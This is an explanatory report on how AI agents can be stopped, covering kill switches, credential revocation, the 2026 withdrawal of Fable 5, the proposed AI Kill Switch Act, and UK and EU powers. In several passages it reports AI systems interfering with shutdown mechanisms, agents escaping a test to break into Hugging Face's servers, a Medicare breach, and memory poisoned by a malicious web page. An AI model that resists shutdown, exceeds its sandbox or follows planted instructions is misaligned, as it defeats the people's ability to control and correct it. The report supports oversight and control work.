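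Totals can also reveal something about individuals, for example if only one person joins the group between two reports. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to each total. In a common version, where each person adds at most one to the total, the noise is typically about 1/*ε*, and a smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy. With *ε* = 0.1, the noise is typically about ten, which hardly matters for a total of 12,400 orders but would make a count of three fraudulent orders useless.

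Privacy therefore conflicts with monitoring most sharply over rare events, which are often the most important. Investigating them requires individual records, and asking an adjudicator for access takes time. But some urgent warnings need very little private information. After the blocked payment, the hospital could immediately send other hospitals the address of the fraudulent web page and the bank account number, without revealing its prices or the names of its staff.

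## How can one agent, or a whole class of agents, be stopped?

A deployer can stop a single agent quickly if it controls the program that runs the agent and the credentials the agent uses. A model developer can stop every agent that depends on one of its hosted models, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it withdrew two models from all users in one evening. Neither action undoes what the agents have already done, and nobody can recall a model whose parameters other people have downloaded.

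### From one action to a whole model

The larger the target, the more harmless work stops with it.

| Target | What to switch off | Who can do it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | A tool call, such as a payment | Deployer, counterparty or automatic monitor | The agent, which may try another way |
| One task | The loop working on that task | User or deployer | The agent's other tasks, and requests it has already sent |
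| One instance and its sub-agents | Their processes and credentials | Deployer or cloud platform | The schedule that starts the next instance |
| All of one deployer's agents | Every agent account, or the deployer's access to the model | Deployer or model developer | The same product at other companies |
| All agents on one model | The servers that run the model | Model developer, or cloud platforms that host it | The agents' own programs, with requests under way |

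Blocking one action disrupts the least, but an agent can often get around the block. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a program that loses one tool may retry, use a different tool or reach the same service through another channel. To stop payments to a suspicious supplier, the hospital should therefore have the payment service refuse all of them, whichever tool the request comes from.

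Ending an instance may leave its sub-agents running on other servers, and unless someone turns off the schedule, it will start a new instance the next night. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists agent retirement as a gap in current guidance. Retiring an agent properly means ending its sub-agents and background tasks, revoking its credentials and keeping the evidence.

The hospital could try to stop all its agents by disabling their accounts at its identity provider. That would not stop any agent running on a shared access key or a person's login, and the figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite suggest most organisations still run agents this way. The model developer could instead close the hospital's account, but this would also cut off staff who use the model for other work.

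An agent's program and the model it uses usually run on different companies' servers, so the program can still complete requests it has already issued after the model stops answering. Interventions can also target chips or electricity. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that an intervention at any of these levels can be narrow or broad: a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Cutting the power is among the bluntest options. According to Perez, it may also destroy the logs that investigators need, while leaving messages and orders in place.

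Whoever orders a stop needs to know the source of the problem, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge will take several broad measures at once. The hospital can prepare for simpler cases by keeping an emergency telephone number for each company its agent depends on.

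### Why the stop must lie outside the agent

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) compares an AI kill switch to an emergency-stop button or the control rods of a nuclear reactor. In each case, the means of stopping the process is outside it and does not depend on it.

The same design suits agents because a model's output has no effect until ordinary software acts on it. People can revoke that software's credentials, close its accounts or cut its connections, whatever the model produces. An instruction to stop when asked, however, works only if the model follows it. In controlled tests, some models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, though the tests don't establish how often this happens. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers developers a way to screen agents for this behavior before release.

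IMDA recommends running kill switches on a separate control plane, a set of management systems the agent cannot change. If the purchasing agent had administrator rights on its own server, it could restart a process that staff had ended. Staff should also check the payment service's records to confirm that the agent has stopped, because the agent's own report could be wrong.

A stop control placed outside the agent can still be attacked. In 2017, investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An agent's stop control is also software, so an attacker could disable it, or use it to halt a hospital's purchasing during an emergency. The control therefore has to check who is giving the order. In the *Agents of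 Chaos* experiment, one agent shut itself down for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name.

### Revoking authority and ending a process

Ending an agent's process stops its computation, while revoking its credentials cancels its authority, so other systems refuse its requests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that revocation works without the agent's cooperation because it invalidates every credential derived from the original one, including those of sub-agents.

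A revocation has to reach every service that accepts the credential. A service can check with the issuer each time an agent presents a credential, so revocation takes effect at once. Or it can check only the signature and expiry time, which is faster, but then a revoked credential works until it expires. If a credential lasts for time *T* and is revoked at a random moment, the agent keeps its access for another *T*/2 on average. That is five minutes for the hospital's sub-agents, whose credentials last ten minutes, and four hours for the main agent, whose credential lasts eight hours.

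Short credential lifetimes reduce this delay but require frequent renewals. A million agents renewing every ten minutes would make about 1,700 requests a second. If the server that issues credentials failed for more than ten minutes, all the agents would lose access, even though nobody had decided to stop them.

Some researchers propose applying the same principle to AI chips, which would work only while a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing their authorisation. Perez observes that the chips would then stop by default, instead of running until someone stopped them. The usefulness of this control would depend on who decides whether to renew and what evidence they have.

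Revoking an agent's credentials and ending its process cover different risks. If the hospital only revoked the credentials, the agent could still visit any website that doesn't require them. If it only ended the process, another program could use the credentials left behind. This happened at OpenAI in July, when a model in a separate test found key material from earlier agent activity.

### A stop in the middle of an order

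Suppose a faulty scanner records zero surgical gowns in a hospital's inventory system when the storeroom holds 900. The purchasing agent starts to order more. A monitor flags the unusual purchase, and at 02:15 the technician on duty ends the agent's processes and revokes its credentials.

| At 02:15 | Effect of the stop | What staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gloves ordered and paid for, 2,400 dollars | None | Nothing, because the order was correct |
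| Gowns ordered but not paid for, 4,800 dollars | The payment service refuses to pay | Cancel the order with the supplier |
| A second order of gowns, not yet sent | The agent cannot send it | Nothing |
| Two sub-agents comparing syringe prices | They end, if the software keeps track of them | Check that they have ended |
| The next night's run | None | Turn off the schedule and correct the stock figure |

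The unpaid order is harder to deal with because the supplier has accepted it and may pack the gowns before anyone at the hospital calls. If the technician restarted the agent at 03:00 without correcting the stock figure, the new instance would detect the same shortage and might buy the gowns again. To prevent this, the agent's software should record each order before sending it, with a unique number that lets the supplier reject duplicates.

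The technician should block new orders first, then revoke the credentials, end the sub-agents, save the log and memory, and end the main process last.

### What people can undo afterwards

Some effects are easy to reverse because they stay inside the deployer's systems. Software can save an agent's state at intervals and restore an earlier one. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, Google Cloud proposes "agent undo stacks", which group related actions so that a person can reverse them together.

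The Institute holds that whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs should halt the agent and, when necessary, reverse its effects there. Reversing effects outside that environment requires someone else's help. For example, a cloud platform that can restore a deleted file cannot make a supplier return a payment.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* points to existing systems for undoing actions, such as banks voiding fraudulent transactions and social media companies removing posts. Chan and colleagues suggest that two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. They also explain why merchants may resist such reversals. If 1,000 hospitals' agents ordered extra gowns after a false rumour and all cancelled the next day, the supplier might already have hired staff and bought cloth to fill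 the orders.

Easy reversal could also make people careless, since others would bear much of the losses from their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest having users pay a premium or a fixed share of each loss, as with insurance. No reversal scheme can undo a physical injury or make a stranger forget a patient's record. Protection against such harms has to come mainly from limits set before the agent acts.

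### Slowing, suspending and falling back

An operator who is unsure whether something is wrong can start with a measure that is easy to reverse. IBM researchers call this a "containment ladder". For the hospital, the steps could be as follows.

1. Slow the agent: cut its price requests from 60 an hour to six, and its nightly budget from $12,000 to $2,000.
2. Disable one capability: block payments, but let the agent read stock levels and suggest orders for the manager to place.
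3. Suspend it: freeze the agent with its memory intact, so that staff can examine it and perhaps resume the task.
4. Fall back to an earlier version: restore last month's instructions, tools or model.
5. Shut it down: end every process, revoke all credentials and turn off the schedule.

In the earlier monitoring example, about one alarm in six was real after a second check. If the hospital shut down its agent at every alarm, about five of every six shutdowns would be needless. Pausing payments for half an hour at night costs the hospital almost nothing and gives someone time to look. The same pause could be expensive for an agent that trades shares. Slowing the agent would be the wrong response if it were copying patient records, because even a few requests could cause serious harm.

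Falling back to an earlier version does not remove instructions that a malicious web page has planted in the agent's memory. The older model will read the same memory, so the hospital also has to restore an earlier copy of the memory. The older version may also contain a security flaw that the developer has since repaired.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, the American government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was available only to selected organisations. The government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said officials called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes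 to take both models down.

Anthropic received the formal order to suspend access to Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The software developer Willison (2026) had a script calling the model about once a minute. A call shortly before 9:58 p.m. succeeded, and the next one, a minute later, returned an error recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. Access therefore ended more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. This is weak evidence of how fast a developer could act in an emergency, because Anthropic disputed the need for the order.

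The order covered only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An order against one group of agents would likewise cut off everyone if the developer could not tell which requests came from that group.

Anthropic later trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the reported technique. It worked in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. This narrower measure did not exist on June 12.

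The restart was gradual. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved this on June 26. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

### Keeping essential work going

If hospitals, banks and software firms rely on one model, stopping it can cause the kind of correlated failure that the stop should prevent. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns of disruption to daily operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for it. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people", but its other models continued to work, and the newest model had been out for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would probably do far more damage.

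Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. A hospital that relied on it to order gloves and kept a two-week reserve would have run out five days before the model returned, unless staff could order by telephone. A bank whose agents check a million payments a day could not replace them with people overnight.

A backup model is the usual alternative. The hospital should test it on real tasks in advance, because models differ greatly in how they behave, as Gray Swan's test of cheating showed. It should also expect other customers to switch at the same time. Suppose four developers serve a sector, and the largest handles 40% of the work. If its model stopped, the other three would together have to do two-thirds more work. A backup that had passed a customer's own test might still fail under that load.

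An agent can also keep running after its model is stopped if its software switches to a backup model whenever the first returns an error. Switching is useful when the fault lies in the first model, but if the fault is a malicious instruction in the agent's memory, the backup model may carry it out. Deployers therefore need separate signals for "this model is unavailable" and "this agent must stop".

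### Emergency stops on escalators and in chemical plants

Having a stop mechanism does not ensure that anyone will use it. On February 27, 2026, a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference.

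Trained people hesitate to stop too. When a plane's approach to a runway is unstable, the pilot should abandon the landing and try again, but pilots do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to figures cited by Perez. An agent's operator may have even less reason to act, because the danger is harder to see and stopping the agent has an immediate downside.

Perez also had two AI models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis. For agents and physical machines, the main thing missing was the technical means to stop them. The 80% figure is a poor estimate for ordinary agents because the collection includes deepfakes and biased risk scores, and may omit agents that someone stopped in time.

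An escalator can stop almost immediately without much danger, but cutting the power to a chemical plant may release the heat and pressure that the running process contains. Engineers therefore define a safe state in advance, along with the order of steps that leads to it. An agent in the middle of a transaction is more like the chemical plant. For the purchasing agent, a safe state could mean that staff have confirmed or cancelled every order, the agent's credentials no longer work, and the log is complete. Switching off an agent that controls a water plant's power supply could be dangerous, so reaching a safe state might require first handing control to a simpler program or a human operator.

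Stopping an agent differs from shutting down a plant in two ways. Unlike a plant, which stays in one place, an agent can be restarted on another server within minutes. Engineers also design a plant's shutdown for that plant, while one general-purpose agent may work in hundreds of settings with different safe states. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but does not define one, which leaves much of the work of defining it to people who know the setting.

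### Copies that nobody can recall

Every way of stopping a hosted model depends on controlling the servers that run it. With an open-weight model, anyone may have a copy, and the developer can't switch those copies off. Suppose 10,000 people downloaded a model and 99% of them obeyed a request to delete it. The remaining 100 could still spread it again. The Singapore AI Safety Institute therefore treats the release of a model's parameters as irreversible. It estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, so a capability that a developer can withdraw today may, within a year, be available in open-weight models, where it can't be withdrawn.

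Websites that distribute models can remove them, and cloud platforms can refuse to run them. These steps would affect many ordinary users but not someone running a model on a private machine. Chips that need renewed authorisation could extend control to private machines, but only those with the new chips, and withholding authorisation would block the owner's other work along with the model.

Agents that run abroad pose a similar problem even when a company hosts them, because the company may not have to obey another country's orders. The closest precedent may be Conficker, a malicious program that spread between computers from November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses in many countries had to work together to contain it. One participant, quoted by Perez, said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want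 to do".

When nobody can stop the agent itself, its counterparties can still refuse to deal with it, for instance by freezing its account or blocking its address. The agent keeps running and may try elsewhere, so these measures work best when companies quickly share what they know.

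## Who should have the power to order a shutdown?

AI companies usually decide when to stop a model. The American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but it had to use export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes. A bill in Congress would create a shutdown power specifically for AI. The British government rejected a similar proposal in September. The European Union can already make a company withdraw a model from its market.

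The June order succeeded without clear rules. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national-security asset, but no coherent legal framework for when to use that power or what standard to apply.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, but by then he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House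 that his party controls.

The bill applies to a company that operates a covered AI system or a product containing one, offers the system to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. If those prices halved, the computing for a $150 million system would cost $75 million, and the system would no longer be covered. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, which could correct for falling prices.

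Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a system or disabling one capability. The binding rules would be due 90 days after the bill became law, but the department's voluntary standards for shutdown would not be due until 180 days after, so companies might have to comply before they received technical advice.

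An emergency order requires a "covered incident", which must happen outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by a system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
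- a loss of control, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind has a minimum level of harm. Read literally, the last two could cover an agent hiding a minor mistake from its monitor. Agents take so many actions that such incidents might happen every day. Companies would have 15 days to report each one, and the Secretary would nearly always have grounds for some kind of order. The main restraint is that the order must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

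The Secretary would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. No judge would have to approve the order. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check the company's compliance, for example by inspecting it, and report to Congress. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

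A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the department had to respond. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. The bill gives customers no right of appeal, so a hospital that lost its purchasing agent would have to rely on the model developer to challenge the order.

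Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher rate adds up to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than this from one system might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. But the Attorney General could also sue, and a company that ignored a court order would face further penalties.

### Would the bill have covered the incidents behind it?

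*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. The emergency power probably would not have applied to either.

The break-in began during a structured test, and the bill excludes structured testing. OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of that test. The department could reply that the agents left the test when they entered another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) as taking place in a controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so a court could reasonably decide either way. A copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its involvement, so the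 drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

A second obstacle is that OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it used only internally. The bill seems to apply its duties to a system only if the company offers that system to others and earns $500 million from it. The department might argue that OpenAI's public products make it a covered company and that its duties extend to every sufficiently expensive model it runs. If Congress wants to cover such incidents, it could limit the testing exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment and state that the duties apply to internal models.

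Even if the bill had applied, a shutdown order would probably have come too late, because OpenAI did not begin stopping its tests until July 19, a week after the break-in. If OpenAI had first recognised the incident that day, its report would have been due by August 3.

The reporting duty might have helped more in the Medicare case, if the agent's model was covered. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, so it would have had to report it to the department by August 27, two weeks before it emailed the Australian government. But the bill does not require the company or the department to tell the victim.

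Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. The bill gives her argument some support, because it has no direct requirements for isolation or monitoring, both of which failed in that breach.

The June case fails for a different reason. The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but the public accounts do not describe any of the four kinds of covered incident. A Politico article reproduced in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled* (2026) describes a power over models the government "deems too dangerous". The bill's text is narrower, since the Secretary must find that an incident has already occurred. The Commerce Department could still use export controls in a case like Fable 5's because the bill does not limit other powers.

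### Which agents could an order stop?

The bill mainly covers large companies and expensive models, so it would reach most agents only through the model they run on.

| Agent | Could an order under the bill stop it? |
|---|---|
| A hospital's purchasing agent on a large company's hosted model | Yes, through the model or the hospital's account |
| The same agent after it switches to a small company's model | No, if that company earns less than 500 million dollars a year from the model |
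| An agent abroad that uses a covered American model | Yes, through the American company |
| An agent on a model that its developer uses only internally | Doubtful |
| An agent on an open-weight model on a private machine | No |

The firm that built the hospital's agent would be covered only if it met the revenue test itself. The hospital would not be covered, because it uses the agent to buy supplies and does not sell access to it.

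Suspending a "pattern of use" could in principle stop one kind of agent without cutting off everyone else. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same faulty purchasing agent. If the model developer can recognise the agent's requests, the Secretary could order a halt to only those requests. Otherwise, the choice is between leaving the agents running and cutting off many other customers, as Anthropic did in June. Reliable agent identifiers would therefore make a government order less disruptive.

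An order against one model would also miss agents that switch automatically to another supplier, as in the second row of the table. The bill requires the department to consider moving essential work to backup systems, and doing so could keep a faulty agent running.

Lieu's case for urgency concerns closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. In an August interview, he said these models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). His bill fits closed models much better than open-weight ones.

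### Why Britain refused a similar power

A proposed amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have allowed ministers to shut down data centres in the country, rather than make a company stop its model. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the power as a last resort for AI emergencies and reports support from more than ten MPs. The power would apply when an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

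In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called them a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure.

The British government rejected a proposed AI "kill switch" on September 11. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or if developers abroad built a similar one, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the decision understandable. He considers a switch held by one country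 largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI companies and the wider infrastructure, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

This objection is strong when the attack comes from abroad, because an agent on an American server can attack a British hospital even if every British data centre is off. It is weaker when the agent runs in Britain, where cutting its power would stop it. Even then, the order might disable only part of the system. The trade publisher A-Team Insight points out that the model, the backup and the software controlling the agent may all be in different places. An official who does not know how these parts connect might have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and shutting down unrelated services.

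The American government can cut off users in other countries because some of the leading developers are American. Its June order also cut off British users without warning, according to *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article published by the British industry group NEPIC. Britain could not stop an American model worldwide by closing data centres at home.

The British government has since sought other powers. It had already declined to support a ban on developing superintelligent AI but was "exploring" targeted national-security measures, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On October 19 it proposed its own amendment to the cybersecurity bill, aimed at understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

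Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the bill much more broadly. She argues that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refuse. The bill could cover a foreign developer as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model.

Smith criticises the lack of parliamentary scrutiny and worries that such powers could delay access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The British figure predates the proposed power, so it is weak evidence about the power's effects.

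Inspection could reveal a weakness before an incident, but it would not give ministers the power to order an immediate stop. Britain would still depend on companies and foreign governments for that. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

### Powers in the European Union and American states

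The EU treats a dangerous AI system much as it treats a dangerous product. Under its AI Act, national authorities can investigate a system that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights and require the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall can include disabling systems that customers already use. If the company does not act in time, the authority can restrict the system directly. In principle, these powers could apply to an agent from a small developer not covered by the American bill.

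The European Commission has a separate power to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of fines at the highest American rate.

These powers are better suited to a fault that persists for weeks, such as an agent that regularly gives unsafe medical advice, than to an attack that lasts an hour. National authorities can give a company up to 15 working days to correct a system, whereas Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the formal order.

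American states have focused on what developers must do. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not require a kill switch or let an official order a shutdown.

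A state-level power would have the same problem with borders as a British one. If New York ordered a halt, a developer that could not reliably identify users in the state might have to cut off the whole country. Lieu favours federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. A competing federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep state laws that are more protective, but no bill text has followed.

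### Arguments over government control

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act point out that no law guarantees that a developer can shut its models down. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring this ability. The question as described was about the ability to shut a system down, so voters who supported it may not want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

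Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares a shutdown capability to the brakes that allow a car to go fast. He expects companies that can stop their agents to win customers and enter riskier markets. If he is right, many companies will build one without a law requiring it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but researchers do not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

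The case for a government order is stronger when a company has reasons not to shut down its own model. Suppose a model appears to be attacking banks. Stopping it would cost the developer $100 million and its customers $400 million, but would prevent $5 billion in damage if the attack is real. Stopping the model reduces total expected losses if the chance of a real attack exceeds 10% ($500 million divided by $5 billion). If the developer expects to pay for only $200 million of the damage, it has a financial reason to wait until the chance exceeds 50% ($100 million divided by $200 million).

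Unlike developers, officials can be biased toward ordering a shutdown. An official who would be blamed for an attack but lose nothing from a needless shutdown might order one when the chance of an attack is only 1%. Officials might also hesitate to stop a popular service, or know too little to estimate the chance of an attack. Better evidence would help both developers and officials decide. A law could also make developers pay for more of the harm they cause, and require officials to justify the disruption they order.

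Disruption is the most immediate concern for businesses. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a shutdown order could interrupt work at companies that depend on the affected model. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capabilities, but does not repeat this requirement for emergency orders. It also provides no compensation for a mistaken shutdown.

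The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims in its title that a kill switch would cause catastrophe. Forged shutdown orders and failures of essential services are real risks, but they do not show that an AI system would be safer without a way to stop it.

A government could also abuse the power. It could use a minor incident to punish a company that had criticised it, or threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated concession. The bill's broad definition of an incident makes this easier. Its confidentiality rule would make abuse harder to detect, because the public could not use freedom-of-information laws to obtain the private data that companies submit. The report to Congress and the right to go to court provide some protection. Export-control law already allowed the government to act in June without the bill's definition of an incident.

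### Companies, regulators and courts

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The bill names the Secretary of Homeland Security, but leaves much of the decision about what to shut down and when to the Secretary's judgement. The main alternatives differ in how quickly they could act and which mistakes they would be likely to make.

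| | Company decides | Regulator decides | Court supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Minutes or hours after noticing | Hours after learning of the problem | Usually longer if a judge must approve first |
| Evidence available | The company's own records | Company reports, intelligence and complaints | What the government and company present |
| Likely mistake | Waiting too long to protect revenue or reputation | Stopping too much on weak or political grounds | Acting too late |
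| Who can correct it | The company, unless the law intervenes | The regulator, Congress or a court | A higher court |

Giving a company the power to shut down its own agents works best when it is watching them and wants to act. In May, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, but the tests continued until July. A regulator could have ordered a stop if someone had told it about the behaviour, while a court could have acted only if someone had brought it a case.

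Waiting for a judge to approve a shutdown would be dangerous when an agent is damaging a power grid, but the delay would have mattered less in June, when no attack was under way. A one-day hearing would have made the government explain the danger and might have produced a narrower order.

A temporary order could combine the speed of a regulator with the independence of a court. The Secretary could stop a system immediately, but the order would expire unless a judge renewed it. American federal courts similarly limit emergency restraining orders issued without notice to the other side, which normally last at most 14 days unless a judge extends them. Under a 14-day limit, the government would have needed a judge's approval to keep Fable 5 offline for the full 19 days. The judge could hear secret evidence in private, and customers such as hospitals could describe how an extension would affect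 them.

The limit could also vary with the action. Suspending one account for a day affects few people, so an official might need only a written reason. Shutting down a model used by millions could require a judge's confirmation within 48 hours. Under the current bill, the Secretary could order either with no fixed end date, and only the company could appeal.

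## Which laws and standards apply when agents work in every sector?

The European Union has a binding general law, the AI Act, but most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Singapore, the United States and several allies have published voluntary guidance on agents, and China has issued a policy document that leaves many details for later. Laws on banking, medicine and contracts already bind the people and companies that use agents.

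Most of these laws apply to an activity, such as lending or prescribing, or to the purpose for which a company sells a product. A general-purpose agent can buy medicine, move money and file forms within an hour. Each step may therefore fall under a different law, while no law covers how the steps combine.

### One hour of purchasing under American law

Suppose the hospital is in the United States and gives its purchasing agent more to do. Different rules apply to each step.

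- Reading stock levels: no special rule applies. If the agent also read the surgery schedule to predict demand, it would see patients' names, and the health privacy law HIPAA would require the hospital to limit that access.
- Negotiating with suppliers' sales agents: contract and competition law apply, as they would to two human buyers. Neither requires an agent to identify itself to another agent.
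- Ordering gloves: under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly all states have adopted, two programs can form a binding contract that no person has reviewed. Federal safety rules for medical gloves apply to the manufacturer, not to the way a buyer's software chooses between brands.
- Ordering morphine: only the registered buyer, or someone with its power of attorney, may sign the order. If the order is electronic, nobody but the holder of the signing key may use it. The agent can prepare the order but cannot lawfully sign it with the pharmacist's key.
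- Paying: commercial banking law determines whether the bank or the hospital bears the loss from a fraudulent payment.
- Filing a form with a government agency: federal law punishes people who knowingly make false statements. If the agent invents a figure and nobody at the hospital notices, there may be no one who knew it was false.

The morphine rule is the strictest because it ties the order to a named person, although its drafters were not thinking of AI agents. The rule on false statements is weak because it depends on what a person knew.

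Nothing on the list governs how the agent starts sub-agents or passes authority to them, or requires a single log of the whole hour. A drug inspector can examine the morphine order and a bank examiner can examine the payment system, but neither would normally check whether hidden text on a price list had influenced both.

### How the EU AI Act classifies an agent

The AI Act does not mention agents as a category. In the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, officials say the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover them, but call their thinking "only preliminary". Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had warned that the definition of an AI system might miss agents' autonomous actions, according to *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025).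 That definition lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, but not actions. However, the list is only illustrative, and an agent's decision to place an order influences its environment, so the Commission's reading seems stronger.

Classification matters more than the definition. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients by urgency.

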